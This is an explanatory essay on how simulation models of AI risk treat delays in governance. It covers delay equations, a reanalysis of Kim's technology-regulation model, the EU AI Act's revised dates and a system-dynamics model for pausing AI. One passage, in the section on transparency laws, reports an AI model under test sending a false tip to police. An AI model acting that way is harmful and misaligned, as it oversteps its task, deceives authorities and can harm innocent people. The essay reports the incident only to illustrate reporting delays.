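# Delayed effects of governance measures in simulation models of AI risk

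## What these models simulate, and why timing matters in them

A simulation model of AI risk calculates, step by step, how AI systems, the harm they cause and efforts to limit that harm change over time. The modeller chooses starting values, and a computer works out each month's values from the previous month's until an end date. Some models include governance measures, such as laws, international agreements, pauses in development or supervision by an authority. The modeller has to assume how long each measure takes to begin and how long it then takes to have an effect. These assumptions can change the result as much as the measure's assumed strength does.

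The models answer "what if" questions, such as how much it would matter whether a law that halved the number of serious AI incidents took effect in 2028 or in 2030. Predicting how many incidents 2030 will bring is a different task, and modellers have long insisted on the difference. *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome study of world population and resources that Meadows, Randers and Meadows published in 1972, contains graphs that run to the year 2100 but states that they are not exact predictions for any particular year. It compares its model to a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will slow down, turn and fall, but predicting where it lands takes precise information about the ball, the wind and the throw. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, likewise writes that a model of how far regulation lags behind AI shows structural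 trends and does not predict events.

A "what if" answer is still no better than the rules behind it. If a model assumes that a law halves incidents, but the real law would lead people to hide them instead, the model's answer to the conditional question is wrong too.

### The parts of a model

Take a deliberately crude story: AI capability grows, incidents follow, the public reacts, and a parliament passes a law.

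Capability in this story is a stock, a quantity that accumulates over time. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, such as the progress that researchers add each year. Incidents per year are also a flow, which feeds a second stock, the total number of incidents the public has lived through. Meadows and colleagues use a tank of water to show that the level alone is not enough to infer the flows, because a steady level can result from a fast inflow and an equally fast outflow, or from a trickle in and a trickle out. Most governance measures act on a flow, and stopping an inflow does not remove what has already accumulated.

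A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. Some loops reinforce the first change, and others counteract it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how to pace AI development, builds on a reinforcing loop in which AI systems can do AI research, so each improvement speeds up work on the next. In a counteracting loop, incidents might alarm the public and lead to a law that reduces further incidents. When both loops operate, the outcome depends heavily on which is quicker.

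In an example with invented numbers, there are 10 serious incidents in year 1, and the number doubles every year as capability grows. The public demands a law once the total reaches 30, at the end of year 2. The law halves the yearly number of incidents from the day it takes effect. Its impact is the difference between this run and the baseline run, which has no law.

| Year | Baseline run, no law | Law works at once (from year 3) | Law works after two years (from year 5) |
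|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Total, years 1–4 | 150 | 90 | 150 |
| Total, years 1–6 | 630 | 330 | 390 |

Over six years the immediate law prevents 300 incidents and the delayed law 240. If the simulation stops after year 4, the delayed law has prevented none. The date at which a simulation stops counting effects is its time horizon, and changing only the horizon changes the delayed law's measured effect from zero to 38 percent of the baseline total. Over the full six years, the delay adds only 60 incidents, because in a series that doubles every year most of the harm comes at the end, when even the late law is in force. This comparison rests on the large assumption that the law is just as strong after the wait.

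Modellers can count incidents, but a catastrophe that ends the scenario happens at most once, so they describe it by its hazard, the chance that it happens in a given month or year if it has not happened already. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. It is less than 12 percent because a catastrophe in one month rules out a first catastrophe in any later month. The gap widens as the cumulative hazard grows. Gan's baseline run has a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, and treats it as a scenario input, not as an estimate of the real risk.

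The example so far treats the public as a single unit, as is usual in system dynamics, which simulates a whole system through its stocks, flows and feedback loops. An agent-based model instead simulates many separate actors, called agents, each following its own rules, and the overall result comes from their joint behaviour. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a study that uses game theory and language models, has four kinds of agent: developers, regulators, users and a "commentariat" of media commentators. The researchers added the commentators because their earlier work had found that regulation was effective only if users based their trust in developers on how well regulators did their job, but had not explained how users would know this. An agent-based version of the example above would not need a fixed threshold of 30 incidents, because the date of the law would depend on who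 heard about which incidents and what they then did.

### The four parts of the response delay

The response delay is the time from a harm or a warning to the moment a measure takes effect. It has four parts, which a leaking pipe can illustrate. The pipe drips inside a wall for three weeks before anyone notices the stain (the recognition delay). The household spends another week arguing about whether the stain is serious and which plumber to hire (the decision delay). The plumber cannot come for ten days (the implementation delay). After the repair, the plaster takes a month to dry, and during that time the wall looks much as it would have without the repair (the effect delay).

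In the AI story, recognition lasts from the first incidents until officials accept that there is a pattern. Decision lasts until parliament passes the law. Implementation lasts while an agency hires staff and writes guidance and companies' grace periods run out. The effect delay ends when companies' changed practices lead to fewer incidents. Separating these delays is useful because different remedies shorten them. Compulsory incident reporting may greatly speed up recognition, but it doesn't shorten a two-year transition period.

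Modellers often merge these delays anyway. Kim uses two numbers, both from the European Union's AI Act. The first is 1.67 years, from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. It combines the recognition and decision delays, and its starting date is debatable because the European Commission had already proposed the Act in April 2021. The second is the implementation delay, the two years from entry into force until most of the Act's provisions apply. The model has no effect delay, so the gap between technology and regulation closes in an area as soon as the rules cover it.

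That omission can matter, because the effect delay is sometimes the longest of the four. The Club of Rome study simulates DDT, an insecticide that passes from fields into the air and the sea and from there into fish. In the simulation, world use of DDT starts to fall in 1970 and reaches zero in 2000. The amount in fish keeps rising for more than ten years after use starts to fall, and returns to its 1970 level only in 1995. This lag comes after recognition, decision and the start of implementation. The study concludes that a system that imposes controls only after someone has detected harm will probably let the problem get much worse before it gets better.

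Delay can destabilize a population when its members react to the institution that controls them. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) isolates this effect in simulations of 240 agents and an institution that responds to them late. With agents that react to events, the population was stable when there was no delay, and it was still stable in 90 percent of runs at a delay of two time steps. Between two and three steps, it shifted sharply into runaway behaviour, although only the delay had changed. Agents with fixed behaviour stayed stable because they do not react and so create no feedback loop, and the problem was milder with agents that learned from experience. A time step in such a model does not correspond to a month or a year, so the experiment cannot show how quickly a government would need to act. It does suggest that the damage need not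 grow in proportion to the delay, and that a slightly longer delay may do almost no harm or may destabilize the whole system.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) uses the example of a pandemic to argue that the case for a strong intervention can weaken with time, even as knowledge improves. This challenges the usual argument for waiting, which is that it brings better information. Lockdowns and border closures do the most good early, when the evidence is thin. Once the disease is everywhere, the evidence is excellent, but the same measures may no longer work. The paper argues by analogy and says only that AI could behave in a similar way. Whether it does depends on what accumulates or runs out during the wait, which a model can at least make explicit.

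### The postponed policies in *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known demonstration is half a century old and does not involve AI. It comes from system dynamics, a field created in the mid-1950s by Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, the field began with a puzzle at General Electric, where employment at the Kentucky appliance plants rose and fell in a three-year cycle that the general business cycle did not seem to fully explain. Forrester worked through the plants' stocks, flows and feedback by hand, including managers' hiring and layoff rules, and showed that the company was producing the cycle itself. He published *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961, which Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, calls the founding work of the field.

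The Club of Rome, an organisation concerned with global crises, later asked Forrester whether the method could model the strain of a growing population on the planet. He drafted a world model on the flight home from the meeting. His former student Dennis Meadows then led the larger study that became *The Limits to Growth*.

In one run of that study, a package of stabilising policies begins in 1975. Birth control is fully effective, and couples want two children on average. Industry stops expanding and turns its spare capacity to consumer goods. Resource use and pollution per unit of output drop to a quarter of their 1970 levels, and further changes favour services, food production, healthy soil and longer-lasting equipment. The model settles into an equilibrium, but population responds with a delay and keeps growing for some time because so many young people have yet to have children.

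Meadows and colleagues then reran the model with the same policies starting in 2000 instead of 1975. Population and industrial output per person climb much higher before the policies begin, pollution builds up further, and the equilibrium no longer lasts. Shortages of food and resources set in before 2100. This is mostly because the simulated world uses about as many resources in the 25 years of waiting as it used in all 125 years from 1975 to 2100 in the earlier run, or five times as much per year on average. The same policies therefore start with far fewer resources left.

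Delay does far more harm here than in the table of incidents, where a late law still brought most of the benefit of an early one. One reason is that the resource stock drains and never refills. Another is that the modellers treated all non-renewable resources as one generalised reserve. Delay would presumably do less harm in a model that let new materials replace exhausted ones. The run therefore does not prove that postponement is always ruinous, but it gives readers a reason to check whether other models include a quantity that waiting permanently uses up. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, for instance, that quantity is the time left to respond if one of them cheats.

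### Who builds these models

The simulation literature on AI is small and very recent. In *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025), Swarup, who works on agent-based models, was not aware of any that dealt with the harms of generative AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes an "emerging body of work" on how AI development and regulation shape each other, and cites nine items. Governments do not seem to rely on such work yet. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) finds no systematic simulation of regulatory effects in any of the major governance frameworks, and argues that policymakers are in effect running an uncontrolled experiment. It also claims that simulation can answer questions such as how firms will reorganise to escape a "high-risk" label. That seems too strong, because a simulation can show what follows if firms respond in a certain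 way, but somebody still has to find out how they respond.

The people who build these models work in different settings. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca work, between them, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the Spanish National Research Council and two Spanish universities. Their 2025 paper, *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulates an authority that receives more reports of AI risks than it can process. Kim is an independent researcher, and a volunteer team has built a system-dynamics model for pausing AI. Kim's and Gan's models are unusually easy to check, because Kim prints the whole program, which is short, and Gan offers a version that runs in a web browser.

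Nearly all of these models lack data on how AI governance performs over time, because there has been so little of it. They rely on substitutes. Gan fits the model to one scenario and Kim to one law. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which models institutions that lose competence as they hand decisions to AI, draws its yearly rates of loss from research on organisations. Those rates are based partly on the 5 to 15 percent of working knowledge that manufacturers lose per task cycle when they outsource a function, and it is not clear that a rate per task cycle in a factory can be used as a yearly rate in a ministry.

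## Writing a delay into the equations

A modeller who has decided that a new law takes two years to work must also specify how it goes from no effect to full effect. The law might do nothing for two years and then take full effect at once, or it might have a small effect from the first month and slowly approach full strength. Both paths can have an average delay of two years, but they give very different results early in a run.

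### Common forms of delay

Let I be the share of a measure's full effect reached at time t, and let τ be the average delay. The simplest choice is a fixed lag, in which I is 0 until time τ and 1 from then on. It suits a date written into a statute, such as the end of a grace period.

A first-order delay closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap in each unit of time:

dI/dt = (target − I)/τ

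With τ = 2 years and monthly steps, the measure closes one twenty-fourth of the remaining gap to its target each month, so progress is fastest at the start and then slows. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 when the law begins, the solution is I = 1 − e^(−t/τ), which reaches 63 percent after τ, 95 percent after 3τ, and never quite 100 percent. A coarse time step shortens the delay. With yearly steps, the measure closes half the gap each year and reaches 75 percent after two years instead of 63.

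This equation describes a crowd of companies, each as likely to comply in the first month as a company that has not yet complied is in the thirtieth. That is a strange picture of a law that requires audits and paperwork. A chain of first-order delays is usually closer, because everything has to pass through one stage before it can enter the next. Albin (1998), in *Generic Structures*, a teaching paper written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Forrester's supervision, uses wedding invitations as an exercise. A couple posts 200 of them, and an invitation takes three days on average to pass through one post office, the journey and a second post office. Hardly any arrive on the first morning, because they are all still in the first stage. By the fifth day 175 have arrived. For three equal stages the formula is

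I = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), where x = 3t/τ

and putting t = 5 and τ = 3 into it gives 87.5 percent, which is the 175 invitations.

More stages make the individual delays more alike. According to *Time Is Of The Essence* (2020), a mathematical paper on such chains, the standard deviation of the delay is the average divided by the square root of the number of stages. For a two-year average, the standard deviation is two years with one stage, about 14 months with three, about ten weeks with a hundred, and zero with infinitely many, which makes the delay a fixed lag.

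The stages can differ in length, so a modeller can model recognition, decision, implementation and effect as separate stages. If one stage is much longer than the others, however, separating them adds little. Albin compares three equal stages totalling 20 time units with stages of 1, 1 and 18, and the uneven chain behaves almost like a single first-order delay of 20.

The last common form is the S-curve, usually the logistic function:

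I = 1/(1 + e^(−n(t − m)))

Here m is the midpoint, where I is one half, and n is the steepness. The curve solves dI/dt = nI(1 − I), so growth depends on both how much has already happened and how much is left. That makes sense for imitation, where each company that adopts a practice makes the next more likely to follow, but less sense for a deadline. The curve also never starts from exactly zero, and writing it as a function of the date fixes the whole path in advance. If parliament repeals the law halfway through the run, a first-order delay will turn towards the new target, but an S-curve written this way will keep rising.

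The table compares these forms for a measure that begins at year 0, with an average delay of two years in every row. The S-curve has its midpoint at year 2 and takes two years to go from 10 to 90 percent. The last two columns add up the effect over time, so 1.0 equals one year at full strength.

| Form of delay | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Total by year 2 | Total by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
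| Fixed lag | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 8.0 |
| First-order delay | 39% | 63% | 78% | 92% | 0.74 | 8.0 |
| One-year lag, then a first-order delay of one year | 0% | 63% | 86% | 98% | 0.37 | 8.0 |
| Chain of three | 19% | 58% | 83% | 98% | 0.45 | 8.0 |
| S-curve | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0.31 | 8.0 |

By year 10, the form of the delay makes no difference to the total effect. Every form has lost two years of full effect by then, because the delay averages two years and the problem stays the same size. At year 2, however, the total ranges from zero to almost nine months of full effect, depending on the form. A modeller with a short time horizon therefore has to justify the form of the delay as well as its length.

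The form of the delay also matters over long runs if the harm grows. In the earlier example, incidents double every year. If the law has a first-order delay of two years, the missing share of its effect shrinks by 39 percent a year. Because incidents double in the same time, the number that happen because the law isn't yet fully working rises by about 21 percent a year indefinitely. With a fixed lag, that number drops to zero on the day the law applies. In a model with exponential growth, the slow tail of a first-order delay can therefore come to account for most of the harm caused by the delay, even though the table shows only 8 percent of the effect missing at year 5.

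Albin suggests choosing the form of delay by elimination. For goods shipped from a factory to distributors, a first-order delay is wrong because arrivals would peak at the moment of shipping, and a fixed lag is wrong because the goods do not all arrive together. The remaining choice is a chain of three or more stages, and Albin thinks studying the real system to find the exact number is rarely worth the effort. The same reasoning works for a law. A duty that begins on a single date needs a fixed lag, followed by one or more stages for the time companies take to comply, as in the third row of the table. Running the model again with a different form of delay is a separate test that takes little effort.

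### Delays that change during a run

Many questions about governance involve a delay that changes length partway through, for example because an agency hires more staff. The modeller then has to know what kind of quantity is delayed. The manual for the modelling software Vensim distinguishes material delays, which preserve the total amount passing through, from information delays, which keep the output within the range of the input. The two behave identically while the delay time is constant.

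A model should use an information delay for coverage, trust and perceived risk, and a material delay for reports, licence applications and inspections. The difference matters when the delay time changes. In a first-order material delay, the output is the stock divided by the delay time. Suppose a law has reached full coverage with a two-year delay and an input of 1 per year, so the stock holds 2. If the delay drops to one year, the output jumps from 2/2 to 2/1, and the law covers 200 percent of the market, which is impossible. The same jump is correct for a backlog of incident reports, because an office that suddenly works twice as fast closes twice as many cases until the backlog has shrunk.

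The built-in delay functions of modelling programs can produce unexpected results. Vensim's *DELAY FIXED* uses only the delay time from the start of the run, so if a government halves the lag in year 3, the simulation doesn't change. According to isee systems' *Delay builtins*, a delay function in Stella without a stated starting value takes the first value of its input. If the modeller has entered a law at full strength from the first time step, the law then takes effect without delay, and no error message appears. Stella also lengthens a delay that has too many stages for its time step. With monthly steps and 36 stages, a two-year delay becomes three years.

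### Kim's model of technology and regulation

Kim's Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model is a good case for practice because it consists of two S-curves and the area between them. The curve S is the spread of generative AI, and I is the share of it that regulation covers. Time runs in years from the release of ChatGPT. Kim takes the steepness of the technology curve from the rate at which the computing power used to train AI models has grown, doubling about every six months. This gives ln 2/0.5 = 1.386 per year. The midpoint of the curve is at year 1, and the paper does not explain why. Because e^1.386 is 4, the curve simplifies to

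S = 1/(1 + 4^(1 − t))

The regulation curve depends on two delays. The start lag L is the time until regulation covers 10 percent, and the rollout time D is the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent. Since the logistic curve is symmetrical, its midpoint lies halfway through the rollout, at L + D/2. Its steepness is 2 ln 9/D, where the 9 comes from the odds at the two ends of the rollout (1 to 9 at 10 percent, 9 to 1 at 90 percent). Kim sets L = 1.67 years and D = 2.0 years, the two intervals from the AI Act described earlier, so the midpoint is 1.67 + 1.0 = 2.67 and the curve becomes

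I = 1/(1 + 9^(2.67 − t))

The social burden is the area where S lies above I, counted over 15 years. A pocket calculator is enough to estimate it.

| Years since ChatGPT | Technology S | Regulation I | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.3% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 18.7% | 61.3% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 67.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 94.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.2% |

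The gaps add up to 1.49, with the first counted at half because the simulation starts there. The exact area is 1.51, equivalent to society spending about a year and a half with generative AI everywhere and no regulation.

In Kim's model, starting a year earlier (L = 0.67) cuts the burden by 64.2 percent, to 0.54, while shortening the rollout by a year (D = 1.0) cuts it by 30.3 percent, to 1.05. Kim concludes that the timing of intervention has a "structurally higher sensitivity" than enforcement efficiency, by about two to one, and that governments should issue preliminary rules early instead of waiting for a flawless framework.

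### Where the two-to-one result comes from

Two S-curves of the same shape, one shifted to the right of the other, enclose a band 1 high and as wide as the shift, so its area equals the distance between the midpoints. If one curve is steeper, it lies closer to the other in one half of the climb and further away in the other half. These differences cancel, so the area stays the same.

In Kim's baseline the midpoints are 2.67 and 1.0, or 1.67 years apart. The true area is 0.16 smaller, because the simulation starts when S is already at 20 percent and leaves out the part of the band before that. Starting a year earlier reduces the distance to 0.67, a cut of 60 percent. Shortening the rollout by a year reduces it to 1.17, a cut of 30 percent. This arithmetic comes close to the results of a simulation with 10,001 grid points.

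They also show where the two-to-one advantage comes from. The midpoint is L + D/2, so taking a year off L moves it by a year and taking a year off D moves it by half a year. This factor of two follows from measuring L up to the beginning of the rollout and D from there to its end, not from any fact about governments or AI. Kim derives the same factor but presents it as an analytical demonstration that timing matters more.

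The advantage disappears under a different and equally reasonable definition, in which the rules do nothing until the end of the rollout and then apply in full, as with a statutory deadline. Coverage then jumps from 0 to 1 at L + D, so a year saved by the legislature has the same effect whether it comes from L or D. With Kim's technology curve and dates, each improvement cuts the burden by 38 percent.

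The ratio isn't stable even within Kim's own model. The model contains a coefficient for how much of the technology's growth turns into social impact, which Kim sets to 1 to simulate the greatest possible pressure. At 0.5, the early start cuts the burden by about 80 percent and the shorter rollout by only 13 percent, a ratio of about six to one. The technology curve now levels off at one half, so regulation catches up while regulation is still in the lower part of its climb, and speeding up the second half of the rollout has no remaining burden to reduce. An early start may well be worth more than a quick rollout, but the case for it would have to rest on what each costs and on how regulated companies behave.

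Kim writes of "super-exponential" growth and gives the technology curve, S, a doubling time of six months, but a logistic curve doubles at that rate only while it is close to zero. S starts at 20 percent and reaches 33 percent after six months, rather than the 40 percent that doubling would give. By year 4 (the end of November 2026), it is almost flat. The model therefore treats AI as a single invention that spreads once and then stays the same, so rules that have caught up with it never go out of date.

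The model leaves out the quality of the rules, one of the two omissions that matter most for anyone drawing policy from it. The curve I measures only how much regulation covers, so a useless rule that covers everything closes the gap as well as an excellent one. This undercuts Kim's advice to start early with soft law, because haste can do no harm in the model. Whether waiting improves the rules in practice is an open question. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the European Union's recent postponement of parts of the AI Act gained time but left the Act's main faults, overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, largely in place. If Raposo is right, the delay reduced coverage and did little to improve quality. If the extra time does produce workable technical standards, Kim's model would still show only the lost coverage.

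The model also omits any effect of regulation on technology. S depends only on the date, so strict rules cannot slow the spread of AI and trusted rules cannot speed it up. L is a constant, so a growing gap does not make the legislature act faster. Because the model has no feedback loop, it can show how a delay adds up but not how one arises. Kim proposes fitting the curves to the spread of the internet and mobile phones. This would improve the inputs but would not remove the factor of two, which comes from the definition of the midpoint.

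### The AI Act's dates after the postponement

Kim took D from the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems did not begin to apply on that date, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The table gives the current timetable. Most of it follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The dates for general-purpose models and public-sector systems already on the market come from the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

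| Date | What begins to apply | Years after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | 0 |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions; duties on AI literacy | 0.5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models | 1.0 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement | 2.0 |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2.3 |
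| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 3.0 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 3.3 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | 4.0 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 6.0 |

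Only the Annex III and Annex I dates moved back, by 16 and 12 months respectively, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are published, so companies should not count on another extension. The Annex III date had not changed by 24 November 2026, when Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was consulting on a form that some users of high-risk systems will need once the Annex III rules apply.

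D, counted from entry into force, is now 3.34 years for Annex III and 4.0 years for Annex I. Everything else in the rerun below is the same as in Kim.

| Dates used | D | Distance between midpoints | Burden | Cut from starting a year earlier | Cut from a rollout a year shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's original | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.51 | 64.2% | 30.3% |
| Annex III, as amended | 3.34 | 2.34 | 2.19 | 44.6% | 23.2% |
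| Annex I, as amended | 4.0 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 38.4% | 20.2% |

For Annex III, the postponement raises the burden by 45 percent. In every row, starting a year earlier removes about 0.97 from the burden and a shorter rollout removes about 0.5. The percentage reductions fall only because the total has grown. The 64 percent figure for acting a year earlier therefore depends on how slow the rest of the process was.

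With the Annex III dates, L happens to be 1.67, exactly half of 3.34. Halving the start lag now moves the midpoint by the same amount as halving the rollout time, so shortening the lag no longer has an advantage over shortening the rollout by the same proportion.

The form of the delay matters here at least as much as the new dates. Kim's S-curve spreads the postponement over the whole rollout, so 16 extra months push the midpoint back by only eight months and raise the burden by about 0.7. With a fixed lag that ends on the application date, the same postponement raises it by about 1.3. The fixed lag more accurately represents a duty that starts on a particular day. A model of the whole Act would need a separate fixed lag for each group of duties, each acting on its own kind of harm.

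A modeller interested in the most capable AI systems should use the dates for general-purpose models, not those for high-risk systems. Duties for new general-purpose models began to apply one year after entry into force, and the Omnibus did not change them. Kim's hypothetical "efficient" rollout of D = 1.0 therefore matches the actual legal timetable for the models that a paper on generative AI mostly covers. The Commission's power to fine their providers came a year later, on 2 August 2026, so a modeller who believes that only fines change behaviour would return to D = 2.0.

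Legal dates are a lower limit on the delay. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the Act. By November 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report, 16 of the 27 had missed the deadline. Six had named no authority, and ten had made only a provisional choice that still needed formal approval. At the European level, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, while an open letter urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market as further steps. A curve that reaches 90 percent on the application date does not account for these delays in enforcement.

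Systems already on the market lengthen the delay. The high-risk rules cover a system released before the application date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amending regulation, a provider may keep selling new units of an old design without meeting the new requirements. Most existing designs therefore remain exempt, apart from those intended for public authorities. If companies replaced a quarter of their old systems each year (an invented figure), more than half would still be exempt two years after the rules began to apply. In a model, this replacement rate corresponds to a first-order delay of about four years on top of the fixed lag.

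The European Union postponed the dates because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The length of the delay therefore depended on how this preparation was going, which a constant D doesn't capture. A modeller can represent this dependence by having the rules apply only once the stock of finished standards and working authorities is large enough, with the stock growing at a rate that depends on staff, money and political attention.

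## Modelling the route from harm to regulation

Unlike Kim's model, the volunteer team's model for pausing AI puts the delay inside a feedback loop, in which AI progress causes harm, harm creates political pressure, and the resulting rules slow AI progress. Will Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, posted in June on LessWrong, a forum where many contributors use pseudonyms.

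The model came out of a three-month online programme for AI safety projects. The team's task, as described in the programme's announcement, *AI Safety Camp 11*, was to map routes to an international treaty that pauses AI development and provide strategic insights for the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. The team did not have to assume that a treaty was the best option, but it included only causal stories related to governance that limits AI capability. The model therefore cannot show whether a pause would do more good than, for example, better preparation for accidents.

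### Three layers and four loops

The bottom layer, "reality", contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These feed "perception", which covers present and expected harms. Perception feeds "response", where public concern, activism and industry influence shape national and international regulation. Regulation in turn affects reality.

Four core loops connect the layers:

- **Capability** reinforces itself, because each advance provides better research tools and attracts investment.
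- **Safety research** also benefits from more capable AI, as a tool and as something to study. But the same advances make AI systems more powerful and so harder to control.
- **Public grievance** grows with the costs that AI imposes on society and with the risk of losing control of it. Grievance leads to regulation, which limits capability.
- **Political influence** determines how easily harm turns into regulation. Activists speed this up and companies with a stake in AI obstruct it. As the economy comes to depend on AI, the industry has more money to lobby against a pause, and this protects its further growth.

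Companies can also weaken the pressure for regulation without opposing any law. Voluntary commitments make binding rules look less necessary, and a company can narrow the meaning of "safety" to low-stakes problems it can solve.

All quantities run from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person), and many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that level. A run is therefore useful for studying a measure only if the measure takes effect before capability reaches 1. If capability starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, it reaches 1 after 40 months, which leaves only ten months to study a rule that takes 30 months to arrive. The common scale makes it easy to connect very different quantities, but nobody knows how to measure some of them, such as public grievance, on that scale.

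### Sudden incidents as a smooth rate

Public anger about AI often follows a few headline events that happen at unpredictable times. The model replaces these events with a smooth "incident rate", which the team describes as something like an expected value. The smoothing is convenient, but it can remove the political effect of a shock.

Suppose that a major incident happens every two years on average and adds 1 unit of grievance, and that grievance fades by 63 percent over a year. Parliament acts when grievance reaches 0.8, so it acts after the first incident, which takes grievance to 1. A smooth version of the model spreads the same harm evenly, adding half a unit per year, and grievance levels off at 0.5. Average grievance is the same in both versions over the long run, but in the smooth one parliament never acts. With a threshold of 0.4, the smooth version would make the opposite error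 and produce a law even in a decade that happened to have no incidents.

### Loss and delay along the chain

The team's main finding is that the path from AI progress to regulation has many steps, each of which weakens the pressure for regulation and adds delay. People have to hear of an incident, care about it and put pressure on politicians. Politicians then have to make a rule, and the rule has to take effect. If each of these five steps takes six months and passes on 70 percent of the pressure, the whole chain takes 30 months and passes on about 17 percent (0.7⁵) of the original pressure.

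Both problems get worse when harm is growing. If harm doubles every year, it is 5.7 times as large after 30 months, so a rule scaled to 17 percent of the original harm is scaled to only 3 percent of the current harm. The table uses these invented numbers to compare ways of improving one step.

| Change to one step | Total time | Pressure passed on | Relative to harm on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
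| None | 30 months | 17% | 3.0% |
| Takes one month instead of six | 25 months | 17% | 4.0% |
| Loses no pressure | 30 months | 24% | 4.2% |
| Skipped altogether | 24 months | 24% | 6.0% |
| Increases pressure by half | 30 months | 36% | 6.4% |

The table treats time and loss as independent, which probably understates the value of speed. If pressure weakens because people forget, a slower step loses more of it. At the rate of fading in the previous example, 92 percent of the pressure remains after one month and 61 percent after six.

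Multiplying the percentages also assumes that regulation increases in proportion to pressure, so that 17 percent of the pressure produces 17 percent of the regulation. Parliaments more often either pass a law or don't. In a model with a threshold, 17 percent of the pressure may produce no law, and small improvements early in the chain may make no difference until together they raise the pressure to the threshold.

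### Transparency laws and amplified pressure

Petillo and colleagues value transparency laws because of this chain. They argue that such laws could be important, even if they look too weak to matter, if they greatly shorten the time the government takes to respond to later incidents. An official who receives a report directly from a developer does not have to wait for journalists to find the story or for voters to become angry.

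A recent case shows how long an incident can take to reach the authorities. In July 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the company detected the incident in late September and told the police in early October. A duty to report at once would have saved only the last few days or weeks. Most of the delay came before the developer knew, so a reporting law would also have to require developers to look for such incidents.

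A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress sets a deadline of this kind. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In the five-step example, cutting one step from six months to three days still leaves a total delay of just over two years. To shorten it much further, officials would have to act on the report without waiting for public anger and a new law, which they could do only if they already had the power to intervene.

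The team's own example of a "transparency bill" is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from September 2025. The label is odd for a bill that, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would force the most powerful developers to submit their models for government testing before release. If testing can reveal a danger, the government could learn of it before any public incident, so the bill would do more than speed up the chain.

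Laws meant to shorten the route from harm to regulation must go through that route themselves. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would impose incident-reporting duties, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

Under the EU's AI Act, a dangerous failure that happens to cause no harm may create no pressure for regulation, however short the reporting deadline. The Act counts an incident as "serious" only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's drafters did not adapt this definition when they added the rules for AI models.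 US federal guidance from October 2026 does include near-misses, but Hoefer says it is voluntary.

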